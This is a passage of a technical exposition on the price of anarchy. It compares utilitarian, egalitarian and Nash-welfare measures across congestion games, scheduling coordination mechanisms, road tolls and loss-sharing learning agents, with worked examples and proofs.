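A constant can also change which price is larger. Suppose the only equilibrium of a game has costs (1, 5), and the best outcome on both measures has costs (0, 3).

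| Constant added to every cost | Utilitarian price | Egalitarian price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 9 | 1.14 | 1.17 |

When the constant is large, the two prices have nearly the same denominator per player, so the difference between them depends on the absolute loss, which is 1.5 for the average player and 2 for the worst-off player.

Worst-case bounds are less sensitive to added constants than the price of a single game is. The bounds of 5/2 and 4/3 for linear delays already allow for constant delays, and adding a positive constant only moves a price towards 1. Adding a negative constant can push a price above the bounds, as in the earlier game with delay $x - 1$, where both prices were infinite.

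If the constants differ between players, the total still rises by the same amount in every outcome, but the worst-off player may change. In the A/B game from the start, both players have cost 3 if they pick A, and their costs are (0, 5) if they pick B. Adding 3 to all of player 1's costs gives (6, 3) for A and (3, 5) for B. The equilibria don't change, but B now has the lowest maximum cost and A is the worst pure equilibrium. The egalitarian price falls from 5/3 to 6/5.

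*When Smoothness is Not Enough* states that constants like these never change the price of anarchy, but there the social cost is a separate function that stays fixed when the players' costs change. This model is right for a toll, which changes what drivers pay but not how the planner counts delay.

### Rescaling one player

Multiplying every player's costs by the same positive number leaves both ratios unchanged. Multiplying only one player's costs can change them, even though it doesn't affect that player's choices, including choices between gambles. The standard theory of choice under risk, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, therefore determines each person's utility only up to that person's own scale and zero point.

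Shilov, Nax and Bolognani use a two-player game, in which higher payoffs are better, to show that the price of anarchy can depend on the units. Both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, so the utilitarian price is 6/4 = 3/2. If we multiply player 1's payoffs by 3, mutual cooperation gives (9, 3), mutual defection gives (6, 2), and the outcome in which only player 1 defects gives (12, 1). That last outcome now has the highest total, 13, so the price becomes 13/8.

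By contrast, the ratio for Nash welfare, the product of the payoffs, does not depend on the units. The product is 9 for cooperation and 4 for mutual defection, a ratio of 9/4. After the rescaling, the products are 27 and 12, and the ratio is still 9/4. Any factor applied to one player's payoffs multiplies the product in every outcome, so it cancels in the ratio.

We can compute the ratio for the smallest payoff in the same game.

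| Player 1's payoffs multiplied by | Total payoff | Smallest payoff | Product of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 2 | 2.25 |

The ratio based on the smallest payoff happens to be the same for a factor of 3 as for a factor of 1, but it changes with a factor of 4. The outcome in which only player 2 defects then gives (4, 4), and its smallest payoff is twice the 2 that player 2 gets at the equilibrium.

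The 2.25 is not comparable with the other columns because it comes from a product, which grows with the number of players. If each of 20 players lost a third of their payoff, the ratio would be above 3,000. The geometric mean (the $n$-th root of the product) removes this effect and gives 1.5 here.

### What can be compared between people

Kenneth Arrow proved that no reasonable rule can combine individual rankings of three or more outcomes into a social ranking if welfare cannot be compared between people. Amartya Sen showed that allowing some comparisons makes more rules possible, and Kevin Roberts, among others, worked out which rules each kind of comparison allows. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present these results for engineers in *Welfarist Control Design*.

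They impose three conditions. Society must prefer one outcome to another if everybody is better off in the first. The ranking of two outcomes may depend only on the costs in those two outcomes. Tiny changes in costs must not overturn a clear ranking.

| What we can compare between people | Objective |
|---|---|
| Gains and losses | Weighted sum of costs |
| Who is worse off | Maximum cost |
| Both | Average cost plus a measure of inequality |
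| Neither | Product of gains over a reference outcome |

In the second row, the three conditions and equal treatment of all players would also allow a planner to minimize the median cost, for example. A further condition rules this out by requiring that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one never count as a loss if it does not reverse their order. In the third row, the measure of inequality can be a multiple $\gamma$ of the gap between the maximum and the average. The objective is then the average when $\gamma = 0$ and the maximum when $\gamma = 1$.

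In the last row, the only rules that meet all three conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's costs determine the ranking. The product becomes possible if the ranking may also depend on one fixed reference outcome.

Hall and colleagues apply this to a grid operator who must cut households' solar output. If a lost unit of power hurts every household equally, the operator can minimize the total cut. If the operator can tell who suffers most but not by how much, it can equalize the cuts. If households' losses are private and can't be compared, it can maximize the product of the amounts that households may still generate, with a complete shutdown as the reference point.

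Hall and colleagues show that if we put everybody on one scale by dividing each person's cost by the range it covers, the ranking of two outcomes can depend on a third. Suppose outcomes $x$, $y$ and $z$ have costs (2, 4), (4, 2) and (3, 3). Each person's costs cover a range of 2, so $x$ and $y$ tie with a rescaled total of 3. If the costs in $z$ change to (1, 8), the ranges become 3 and 6, and $x$ has the lower rescaled total, 4/3 against 5/3, although the costs in $x$ and $y$ have not changed.

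Roberts later took a more critical view of the approach, arguing in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (2006) that even when both levels and differences are comparable, the possible rules must ignore a range of distributional issues.

These results concern only the ranking of outcomes, but a price of anarchy is a ratio, so it depends on more than the ranking. In the two-player game above, squaring everybody's payoffs leaves the ranking by smallest payoff unchanged but raises the ratio from 3/2 to 9/4. To say that an equilibrium is 1.5 times worse for the worst-off player, we need a common unit and a common zero. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues prove that, for the sum, if only gains and losses are comparable, a ratio of two differences between totals is meaningful but a ratio of two totals is not. For the Nash welfare, plain ratios are meaningful because its definition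 already includes the reference outcome.

### Measuring savings from a reference cost

*Invariant Price of Anarchy* sets the zero of each player's cost scale at a reservation cost $c_i^{\max}$, the cost at which player $i$ would rather not take part. For a driver, this is the delay at which they would stay at home. The player's saving in outcome $s$ is $\Delta_i(s) = c_i^{\max} - c_i(s)$, and the price of anarchy compares the best possible welfare with the welfare at the worst equilibrium. An access road raises a driver's cost and reservation cost equally, so it doesn't change the saving.

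Several objectives for savings belong to one family with a parameter $\rho \ge 0$. With equal weights, the welfare is

$$W_\rho(s) = \sum_i \frac{\Delta_i(s)^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho} \quad (\rho \ne 1), \qquad W_1(s) = \sum_i \ln \Delta_i(s).$$

For $\rho = 0$ this is the sum of the savings. For $\rho = 1$ it ranks outcomes by the product of the savings, and as $\rho$ grows it approaches a ranking by the smallest saving. A higher $\rho$ gives more weight to players who save little. The savings must be measured in a common unit unless $\rho = 1$.

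When $\rho$ is above 1, $W_\rho$ is negative, and a ratio of two such values doesn't measure a loss. We can avoid this by converting each value to the saving that would give the same welfare if every player had it, and taking the ratio of those savings. For $\rho = 0$ this is the average saving, for $\rho = 1$ the geometric mean, and as $\rho \to \infty$ it approaches the smallest saving.

The table converts costs to savings for the original A/B game, using the same reservation cost for both players. If the reservation cost is 7, the savings are (4, 4) in outcome A and (7, 2) in outcome B. Both outcomes are pure equilibria, so the price of anarchy is the better outcome's social savings divided by the worse outcome's.

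| $\rho$ | Reservation cost 7 | Reservation cost 9 | Reservation cost 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 1.13 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| 1 (Nash welfare) | 1.07 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 1.08 | 1 |
| Limit (minimum) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

With a reservation cost of 7, the Nash price is lower than both the utilitarian and the egalitarian price, so the price does not change steadily between the two ends of the family. The reservation cost also affects which outcome is better by the product, with A better below 9 and B better above 9.

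The reference removes one arbitrary number but introduces another that matters just as much. In Pigou's network, the utilitarian price of savings is 3.5 if drivers would stay at home at a delay of 1.1, 1.25 if they would stay at home at 2, and 1.03 if they would at 10. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* assumes in its traffic model that travellers have no convenient alternative, so their reservation costs are large, which pushes all the prices towards 1.

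The reference also changes who counts as worst off. A commuter who drives for 90 minutes but would have accepted 180 saves 90 minutes. One who drives for 20 minutes but would have accepted 30 saves 10, and so is worse off by this measure.

Shilov, Elokda and colleagues suggest the uncontrolled traffic equilibrium as the reference when a planner chooses a new routing, since it is what drivers get if they cannot agree on a change. This makes sense for bargaining but not for a price of anarchy, because all savings at the equilibrium would be zero and the price would be infinite whenever the planner could make everybody better off.

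### Smoothness with products

Roughgarden's smoothness argument adds up the players' costs, so its constants change when we rescale one player. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani replace the sums with products. Let $v_i(s) > 0$ be player $i$'s payoff above the reference, and let

$$W(s) = \prod_i v_i(s)^{\theta_i}, \qquad \theta_i > 0, \quad \sum_i \theta_i = 1.$$

With equal exponents this is the geometric mean. A game is multiplicatively smooth with constants $\Lambda \ge 1$ and $0 < \lambda \le 1$ if, for every two outcomes $s$ and $s^*$,

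$$\prod_i v_i(s_i^*, s_{-i})^{\theta_i} \ge \frac{1}{\Lambda}\, W(s^*)^{\lambda}\, W(s)^{1-\lambda}.$$

The left side uses the same unilateral deviations as Roughgarden's inequality. The exponents on the right add up to 1, so scaling one player's payoffs by a constant multiplies both sides by the same factor.

If $s$ is a pure equilibrium and $s^*$ an optimum, no player gains by switching, and therefore

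$$W(s) \ge \prod_i v_i(s_i^*, s_{-i})^{\theta_i} \ge \frac{1}{\Lambda}\, W(s^*)^{\lambda}\, W(s)^{1-\lambda}.$$

Dividing by $W(s)^{1-\lambda}$ and taking the power $1/\lambda$ shows that the price is at most $\Lambda^{1/\lambda}$.

For $\lambda = 1$ the bound extends to coarse correlated equilibria, provided that we judge a random outcome by the players' expected payoffs:

$$\prod_i \mathbb{E}[v_i(s)]^{\theta_i} \ge \prod_i \mathbb{E}[v_i(s_i^*, s_{-i})]^{\theta_i} \ge \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_i v_i(s_i^*, s_{-i})^{\theta_i}\Big] \ge \frac{1}{\Lambda}\, W(s^*).$$

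The first step is the equilibrium condition, the second is Hölder's inequality and the third is smoothness.

Shilov, Nax and Bolognani apply this to games in which each player picks one resource, and a resource's payoff falls as the total weight on it grows. Player $i$ has weight $w_i$, all weights add up to $T$, and $\theta_i = w_i/T$. Each payoff function is a sum of terms $\alpha x^{-d}$ with $\alpha \ge 0$ and $d$ at most $p$. When $p = 1$, these games include those in which players share pots of money equally.

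Let $k_j$ and $o_j$ be the weight on resource $j$ in $s$ and in $s^*$. A player who switches to resource $j$ finds at most $k_j + o_j$ there. Multiplying the weight on a resource by $t \ge 1$ divides its payoff by at most $t^p$, so the switcher gets at least $(1 + k_j/o_j)^{-p}$ times its payoff in $s^*$. Smoothness with $\lambda = 1$ therefore holds if $\Lambda$ is at least the $p$-th power of

$$\prod_j \Big(1 + \frac{k_j}{o_j}\Big)^{o_j/T} \le \sum_j \frac{o_j}{T}\Big(1 + \frac{k_j}{o_j}\Big) \le 2,$$

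where $j$ runs over the resources in use in $s^*$. The first inequality holds because a geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean with the same weights. The price is therefore at most $2^p$ for pure and coarse correlated equilibria.

In an example with $p = 1$, two players choose between a pot of 2 and a pot of 1. If both choose the larger pot, each gets 1, and a player who switched would also get 1, so this is an equilibrium. If they choose different pots, they get 2 and 1. The Nash price is $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, whatever units either player uses.

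### Nash welfare for costs

Bilò, Monaco and colleagues (*Nash Social Welfare in Selfish and Online Load Balancing*, 2020) had already proved that the worst-case price over pure equilibria is exactly $2^p$ when the social cost is the geometric mean of the players' costs. In their games, each player chooses one resource from its own list, and delays are polynomials of degree at most $p$ with nonnegative coefficients. The result holds whether or not the players have equal weights.

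With linear delays, a chain of links can give a price close to 2. Suppose there are four players and five links in a row, and player $i$ can use link $i$ or link $i+1$. With $x$ users, the links have delays $8x$, $4x$, $2x$, $x$ and $x$. If each player uses their first link, the costs are (8, 4, 2, 1). This is an equilibrium, because player 1 would still have a cost of 8 as the second user of link 2, and the other players wouldn't gain by switching either. If everybody moves one link along, the costs are (4, 2, 1, 1). Every player's cost halves except the last player's, so the geometric mean falls by a factor of $2^{3/4}$, about 1.68. With $n$ players, the factor is $2^{(n-1)/n}$, which approaches 2 as $n$ grows.

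Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but the utilitarian proofs do not work for the logarithms. Bilò and colleagues point out that applying them would bound the ratio of two logarithms, whereas the price depends on their difference.

They also give tight bounds for very many small players and compare both cases with the utilitarian worst cases. The finite-player columns are for players of equal weight.

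| Degree $p$ | Nash, finite players | Utilitarian, finite players | Nash, very many players | Utilitarian, very many players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.44 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 9.58 | 2.09 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 8 | 41.5 | 3.02 | 1.90 |

With very many players, the Nash price is the higher one. In Pigou's network, everybody has a delay of 1 at equilibrium. If a share $z$ of the drivers uses the variable road, the geometric mean of the delays is $z^z$, which is lowest at $z = 1/e$. Then 37% of the drivers have a delay of 0.37 and the rest have a delay of 1, so the geometric mean is 0.69 and the price is $e^{1/e}$, about 1.44. Large proportional savings for a few drivers count for more in a geometric mean than in an average.

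The low bounds for finite players depend on each player using a single resource. In general congestion games with linear delays, where a player can use several resources, Bilò and colleagues find a worst-case Nash price of $n$, while the utilitarian worst case is still 5/2.

The Nash price doesn't change when one player's costs are rescaled, but it can change when a constant is added to the costs, because it has no reference cost. If drivers in Pigou's network must first cross an access road that takes 1 unit of time, the Nash price falls from 1.44 to about 1.16. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani remove this dependence by measuring payoffs relative to a reference point. Their method also gives the $2^p$ bound for costs, but only over pure equilibria. With costs, the proof for coarse correlated equilibria would need an upper bound on a product of expected values, but Hölder's inequality gives a lower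 bound.

### Expected payoffs or expected welfare

Hall and colleagues show that, for the maximum cost, the ranking of two outcomes can depend on whether the expectation is taken before or after the maximum. Two people can share a task at a cost of 8 each, or flip a coin to decide who does it alone at a cost of 10. Sharing gives 8 by either measure, while the coin gives a largest expected cost of 5, which is better, and an expected largest cost of 10, which is worse.

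The Nash welfare involves the same choice between the welfare of expected payoffs and the expected welfare. Rescaling one player's payoffs multiplies both by the same factor, so requiring that units not matter does not settle the choice. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani use the welfare of expected payoffs because players judge gambles by their expected payoffs.

Their definition can produce a price below 1, which makes equilibrium look better than the optimum. Suppose two players each show a coin. Player 1 gets 9 and player 2 gets 1 if the coins match, and the payoffs are reversed if they differ. In every coarse correlated equilibrium, each player's expected payoff is 5, so the geometric mean of the expected payoffs is 5. Every deterministic outcome has a geometric mean of 3. The definition takes the optimum over deterministic outcomes only, so the price is 3/5. The price would be 1 if the optimum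 could also include randomized outcomes, or if welfare were the expected geometric mean, since the geometric mean is 3 for every outcome.

A bound on the welfare of expected payoffs therefore gives little information about any single round of play. Repetition helps only if the players' turns are arranged. If one of two people must do the 10-point task on each of two occasions, and a coin flip decides who does it each time, each expects a total cost of 10, but half the time one of them does it twice and bears 20. If they take turns, each bears exactly 10.

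## Does a rule that lowers one price lower the other?

A rule that lowers one price of anarchy can raise the other. The best known processing rules for keeping total cost low let the egalitarian price grow with the number of machines, and the best known rules for keeping maximum cost low leave the utilitarian price unbounded. Road tolls can cause the same conflict.

### Two jobs on their slow machines

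Suppose the time a job needs depends on both the job and the machine. Job 1 takes 1 minute on machine A and 100 minutes on machine B, while job 2 takes 100 minutes on A and 1 minute on B. As in the earlier scheduling game, every job on a machine finishes when the machine has done all its work. If each job is on its slow machine, both have cost 100. A job that switched to its fast machine would share it with the other job and finish at 101, so this is an equilibrium. If each job were on its fast machine, both would have cost 1. Both prices are therefore 100, and they grow without limit if we replace 100 with larger numbers.

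The bad equilibrium disappears if each machine runs its shortest job first, because job 1 could then move to A and finish after 1 minute. Running the longest job first would not help, because job 1 would have to wait for job 2 and finish after 101 minutes.

Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati introduced coordination mechanisms, which are sets of such rules, one for each machine. Each machine applies its rule only to the jobs that choose that machine. To compare rules, researchers divide the cost of the worst equilibrium by the lowest cost possible under any assignment and any processing order, which is the same for every rule.

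If a machine never pauses, its last job finishes at the same time whatever the order. The order can therefore change the makespan only by changing which machines the jobs choose, but it changes the total cost directly. For example, suppose a single machine has 100 jobs of 1 minute and one job of 10,000 minutes. The total cost is 15,150 if the short jobs go first and 1,015,050 if the long job goes first, which is 67 times as much. The makespan is 10,100 in both cases.

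### Shortest first keeps the total low

*Inner Product Spaces for MinSum Coordination Mechanisms* (Cole, Correa and colleagues, 2010) proves that the worst-case utilitarian price of anarchy is exactly 4 when the shortest job runs first. When jobs have different weights, the same bound holds for the weighted sum of completion times under Smith's rule, which orders jobs by length divided by weight.

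Here is the proof for jobs of equal weight. Let $f_i(y)$ be the number of jobs on machine $i$ that take at least $y$ minutes there. The integral of $f_i^2$ adds up the shorter of the two lengths over all ordered pairs of jobs on the machine, including each job paired with itself. Under shortest first, every two jobs on a machine add the shorter length to the total cost once, because the longer job waits for the shorter one. If $C$ is the total cost and $P$ the sum of all processing times, then

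$$\sum_i \int f_i(y)^2\,dy = 2C - P.$$

For jobs of 1 and 3 minutes on one machine, the costs are 1 and 4, and both sides equal 6.

Now let $f$, $C$ and $P$ describe an equilibrium, and $f^*$, $C^*$ and $P^*$ an optimal assignment. A job that moved to its optimal machine would wait only for shorter jobs. Its cost would be at most its own length there plus, for each job on that machine, the shorter of the two lengths. No job gains by moving, so adding up over all jobs gives

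$$C \le \sum_i \int f_i f_i^*\,dy + P^* \le \sum_i \int \Big((f_i^*)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4} f_i^2\Big)dy + P^* \le 2C^* + \tfrac{1}{2}C,$$

and therefore $C \le 4C^*$. The second step uses $ab \le a^2 + b^2/4$. This is a smoothness argument with $\lambda = 2$ and $\mu = 1/2$, so the bound also covers mixed and coarse correlated equilibria.

A rule can lower the price of anarchy even if it makes no assignment less costly. Under equal sharing, a machine divides its capacity equally among its unfinished jobs. The jobs of 1 and 3 minutes finish at 2 and 4 instead of 1 and 4. The short job's extra minute equals the delay it would cause the long job under shortest first. Since a job's finishing time now includes the delays it causes, jobs have more reason to avoid machines where they would delay others. Cole and colleagues prove that the worst-case utilitarian price falls from 4 to 2.5. When jobs have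 weights, machines share capacity in proportion to weight and the price is about 2.618, a bound that *Selfish, Local and Online Scheduling via Vector Fitting* proves again with semidefinite programming.

A random order can do better still if each job's chance of going ahead of another is the other job's length divided by the sum of the two lengths. For example, a job of 1 minute goes ahead of a job of 3 minutes with probability 3/4, so each job's expected wait for the other is 0.75 minutes. The worst-case utilitarian price of this rule is between 5/3 and 32/15 (about 2.13). If all orders are equally likely, however, the price grows at least in proportion to the number of machines.

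### Why the makespan needs a different rule

Shortest first can lead to a high makespan because jobs that could run elsewhere can go ahead of jobs that have no alternative. Azar, Jain and Mirrokni construct a family of such games in *(Almost) Optimal Coordination Mechanisms for Unrelated Machine Scheduling*. This is a version with four machines and 32 jobs, in which each job can use only its home machine or the next one.

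| Home machine | Jobs | Minutes at home | Minutes on the next machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | – |

If every job stays at home, all machines finish at 12, which is the lowest possible makespan. Suppose visiting jobs are slightly shorter than local ones, so the shortest-first rule runs them first. Half the jobs from machine 1 then move to machine 2, and both halves finish by 6. The jobs from machine 2 must wait behind these visitors, so half of them move to machine 3, and both halves finish by 12. Half the jobs from machine 3 move to machine 4, and both halves finish by 18. The two jobs from machine 4 cannot move, and they finish at 24 and 30.

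The egalitarian price is 30/12 = 2.5. The total cost is 279 at equilibrium and 216 when every job stays on its home machine, so the utilitarian price is only 1.29. With ten machines, the same construction gives an egalitarian price of 5.5, though it needs almost two million jobs.

Azar and colleagues prove that the egalitarian price is at least $m/2$ for every deterministic rule that fixes a ranking of jobs and uses only their lengths on the machine itself. For shortest first, the price is also at most $m$. *Coordination Mechanisms for Selfish Scheduling* (Immorlica, Li and colleagues, 2006) gives a short proof of this upper bound. If the jobs are added one at a time in the order in which they finish, each raises the makespan by at most its shortest processing time, because it could have used its fastest machine. The makespan is therefore at most the sum of these shortest times, and the optimum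 is at least that sum divided by $m$.

Azar and colleagues' remedy lets each machine compare a job's length there with its length on other machines. A job's inefficiency on a machine is its processing time there divided by its shortest processing time on any machine. In the four-machine game, a job from machine 3 has an inefficiency of 3 on machine 4, while a local job has an inefficiency of 1. If each machine runs its least inefficient jobs first, and machine 2 breaks the tie between visiting and local jobs in favor of the visitors, the equilibrium makespan falls from 30 to 16.

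For any set of jobs, the egalitarian price of this rule is at most $2\log_2 m + 4$. The proof shows that the unfinished work, measured by the time it would take on each job's fastest machine, at least halves every $2T$ minutes, where $T$ is the lowest possible makespan.

Consider the jobs that are unfinished at time $2kT$ and that an optimal assignment puts on machine $j$. Let $q$ be their lowest inefficiency on $j$. The job with this inefficiency needs at most $T$ minutes on $j$ but does not gain by moving there, so $j$ is busy with jobs of inefficiency at most $q$ until time $(2k-1)T$. In the $T$ minutes before that time, $j$ completes at least $T/q$ of work. The unfinished jobs take at most $T$ minutes on $j$ in total, at an inefficiency of at least $q$, so they amount to at most $T/q$ of work. Summed over all machines, the work completed in that interval is at least the work that remains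 at time $2kT$.

The total work at the start is at most $mT$. After the remaining work has halved about $\log_2 m$ times, at most $T$ is left, and all jobs finish soon afterwards. With 1,000 machines, the bound is about 24, while the price of anarchy under the shortest-first rule can be 500 or more.

*Optimal Coordination Mechanisms for Unrelated Machine Scheduling* (2015), the journal version of Azar and colleagues' paper, proves that no local ordering rule can achieve an egalitarian price better than the order of $\log m$. An example with eight machines and seven jobs shows this growth. Each job takes 1 minute and can use only two machines. Four jobs choose between machines $l$ and $l+4$ (for $l$ from 1 to 4), two choose between $l$ and $l+2$ (for $l$ = 1 and 2), and one chooses between machines 1 and 2. All inefficiencies are 1, so the order depends on how ties are broken. Suppose ties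 favour the first four jobs, then the next two. If each job takes its lower-numbered machine, machine 1 has three jobs and finishes at 3, and nobody gains by moving. If each takes its higher-numbered machine, no two jobs share one, and the makespan is 1. Every doubling of the number of machines in this construction adds 1 to the egalitarian price, but the total cost stays below twice the optimum because few jobs wait long.

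### Holding finished jobs back

*Efficient coordination mechanisms for unrelated machine scheduling* (Caragiannis, 2011) gets below this limit by also letting machines delay jobs on purpose. Under its BCOORD rule, a job's finishing time is its machine's load times the $p$-th root of the job's inefficiency. In the two-job example with $p = 2$, a job on its slow machine would finish at $\sqrt{100} \cdot 100 = 1{,}000$ instead of 100, so it would do better to move to its fast machine and finish at 101. If $p$ is of order $\log m$, the egalitarian price is at most of order $\log m/\log\log m$.

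Caragiannis and Fanelli (2016), in *An almost ideal coordination mechanism for unrelated machine scheduling*, report that Abed and Huang proved a matching lower bound for all deterministic rules. Abed and Huang, in *Coordinating Oligopolistic Players in Unrelated Machine Scheduling*, state that several rules achieve a constant price of anarchy for the weighted sum of completion times, but that a constant price is impossible for the makespan.

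BCOORD does not guarantee a pure equilibrium. Caragiannis's ACOORD rule does, because it counts only the load of jobs with lower identification numbers, so the jobs can settle on machines one at a time in that order. The DCOORD rule of Caragiannis and Fanelli guarantees a pure equilibrium without identification numbers, and the maximum cost of its best equilibrium is within a constant factor of the optimum.

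None of these rules limits the utilitarian price. On the single machine with 100 short jobs and one long one, every job has an inefficiency of 1. Under BCOORD and DCOORD, no job finishes before the machine has done all its work, so the total cost is at least 67 times the optimum. The ratio is also at least 67 under ACOORD and under least inefficient first if the long job has the lowest identification number. It grows without limit as the number of short jobs and the length of the long one increase.

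The table gives worst-case prices for jobs of equal weight on $m$ machines. The egalitarian price of equal sharing comes from *Non-clairvoyant Scheduling Games* (2011).

| Rule | Utilitarian price | Egalitarian price | Pure equilibrium guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All finish together | Unbounded | Unbounded | Yes |
| Longest first | Unbounded | Unbounded | No |
| Shortest first | 4 | Between $m/2$ and $m$ | Yes |
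| Equal sharing | 2.5 | Order of $m$ | Yes |
| All orders equally likely | At least order of $m$ | Order of $m$ | No |
| Least inefficient first | Unbounded | Order of $\log m$ | No |
| ACOORD | Unbounded | Order of $\log m$ | Yes |
| BCOORD | Unbounded | Order of $\log m/\log\log m$ | No |
| DCOORD | Unbounded | At most order of $\log m$ | Yes |

The conflict exists even on two identical machines, where shortest first always gives the lowest possible total cost but has an egalitarian price of 3/2. Longest first has an egalitarian price of only 7/6, but its utilitarian price is unbounded.

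### Tolls on a road

A toll can make drivers take account of the delay they cause. On a road with delay $x$, the toll that minimizes total delay is $x$. In the earlier variant of Pigou's network where the constant road takes 1.9, this toll brings the delay plus toll on the variable road to $2x$. Then 95% of drivers take the variable road, and the other 5% take the constant road.

| | Average cost | Maximum cost | Utilitarian price | Egalitarian price |
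|---|---|---|---|---|
| No toll | 1 | 1 | 1.003 | 1 |
| Toll, counting only delay | 0.9975 | 1.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Toll, counting delay and toll | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.90 | 1.9 |

Each row's prices are relative to the lowest possible delays, which are 0.9975 on average and 1 for the worst-off driver. The toll lowers the average delay slightly, to its minimum, but almost doubles the longest delay. If the toll counts as a cost because drivers never get the money back, the average cost nearly doubles too. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* points out that counting such tolls can double the total cost of the best flow.

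The same paper studies what a planner can achieve by making roads slower, for example by limiting access, when the extra delay does count toward the social cost and the amount of traffic is unknown in advance. For two parallel roads with linear delays, the best rule lowers the worst-case utilitarian price from 4/3 to about 1.19. The slowdown has to start abruptly at some level of traffic, because continuous increases in delay never help.

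### Two tolling experiments

*Invariant Price of Anarchy* tests experimentally how the effect of a toll depends on the social objective. The experiments measure outcomes by savings relative to a reservation cost and count tolls as a cost.

The first network has three links, and only Link 2 slows down as traffic grows. One of the two travellers cares more about time, and the other more about distance and money. The study compares no toll on Link 2 with a toll of 4.

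| Objective | Price without a toll | Price with a toll of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of savings | 1.055 | 1.086 |
| Nash welfare | 1.134 | 1.057 |
| Smallest saving | 1.143 | 1.143 |

The toll raises the utilitarian price, lowers the Nash price and does not change the max–min price. Each row uses a different objective, so figures can be compared only within a row.

For the second experiment, the team used OpenStreetMap to build a simplified road network of Zurich with 188 junctions and 525 links. A one-day simulation, calibrated with Swiss population data, supplied 14,178 trips. Business travellers valued time most, commuters less and leisure travellers least. Delays rose with the fourth power of traffic. For each toll per kilometre, the team computed the equilibrium, then searched for the best traffic assignment under each objective with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which improves a traffic flow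 step by step.

As the toll increased, the prices tended to rise and then fall. The utilitarian price peaked at a toll of about 0.00016 francs per kilometre and the max–min price at about 0.00022. Raising the toll from 0.0002 to 0.0006 substantially lowered the utilitarian price but not the other two. On the max–min objective, having no toll did at least as well as any toll in the range.

These rates look too small to influence anyone. At 0.00022 francs per kilometre, a 10-kilometre trip costs about a fifth of a centime. If the unit is actually francs per metre, the rate is a plausible 0.22 francs per kilometre. The difference between the objectives does not depend on the unit, but a city could not use these numbers to set its toll.

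The max–min objective in Zurich is the average saving of the worst-off group, so it does not show whether an individual traveller within a group is badly affected. If all the drivers in the 1.9 example belonged to one group, the toll would reduce the group's average delay from 1 to 0.9975. Judged by delay alone, the toll would count as an improvement for the worst-off group, even though 5% of the drivers would take almost twice as long.

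### What to settle before choosing a rule

A designer first has to define the social cost. This means choosing between total and maximum cost, deciding whether deliberate delays and tolls count as costs, and specifying whether any maximum is over individuals or group averages. As the toll example shows, each of these details can reverse the conclusion about whether a rule helps.

The designer also needs an optimum that stays the same from rule to rule. The scheduling results compare every rule with one optimum, so a lower price means a lower guaranteed cost. The Zurich study recomputes the optimum for each toll, counting the toll as a cost, so its prices do not show which toll leaves travellers better off. For example, in Pigou's original network, drivers with a reservation cost of 2 save 1 on average at equilibrium and 1.25 at the optimum, so the price of savings is 1.25. A toll of 0.5 on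 both roads changes nobody's route, but it cuts the savings to 0.5 at equilibrium and 0.75 at the optimum, which raises the price to 1.5. Comparing the savings at the two equilibria shows that every driver saves 0.5 less with the toll.

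## Can learning agents estimate and lower either price?

Learning agents can estimate a utilitarian price of anarchy for the small part of a game they are currently exploring, and they can lower it by sharing their costs. A similar estimate exists for the egalitarian price, but no agent can compute it from its own cost alone, and lowering it may not help the worst-off agent.

An agent here is a program that adjusts its behaviour step by step to reduce its own cost, which machine-learning researchers call its loss. A designer sets scheduling rules and tolls for everybody, but in *D3C* (decentralized, differentiable, dynamic compromise), Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) let the agents change their own incentives while they learn.

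### Sharing losses without changing the total

Each agent $i$ divides its loss $f_i$ among all the agents, including itself. Let $A_{ij}$ be the share that goes to agent $j$, with each agent's shares adding up to 1. Agent $j$ then tries to lower the mixed loss

$$f_j^A(x) = \sum_i A_{ij}\,f_i(x),$$

where $x$ lists the strategies of all agents. Since each agent's shares add up to 1, the mixed losses have the same total as the original ones in every outcome.

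We can try this on the prisoner's dilemma from the start, with each suspect passing 40% of its cost to the other.

| Outcome | Original costs | Mixed costs |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Only the first defects | (0, 3) | (1.2, 1.8) |
| Only the second defects | (3, 0) | (1.8, 1.2) |
| Both defect | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

Cooperating is now the better choice whatever the other player does, so both prices fall from 2 to 1. Any share above a third is enough. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) gives a method for finding the smallest transfers that make cooperation rational.

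### The price of one learning step

Computing a price of anarchy exactly requires the worst equilibrium and the optimum, which are out of reach in most games. Gemp and colleagues instead restrict the game to the path that the agents cover in one learning step. Each agent moves its strategy a short way in the direction that lowers its own mixed loss fastest:

$$x_i' = x_i - \Delta t\,\nabla_{x_i} f_i^A(x).$$

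The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f_i^A$ is the slope of the agent's mixed loss with respect to its own strategy, and $\Delta t$ is the step size. The local price of anarchy divides the social cost at the worst equilibrium on the path by the lowest social cost on the path. For total cost, it is at most

$$\max_i \left\{ 1 + \Delta t \left[ \frac{d}{dt}\log f_i^A(x) + \frac{\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f_i^A(x)\rVert^2}{\bar\mu\, f_i^A(x)} \right]_+ \right\},$$

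where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The bound holds up to errors of order $\Delta t^2$, provided that losses are positive and their slopes do not change abruptly.

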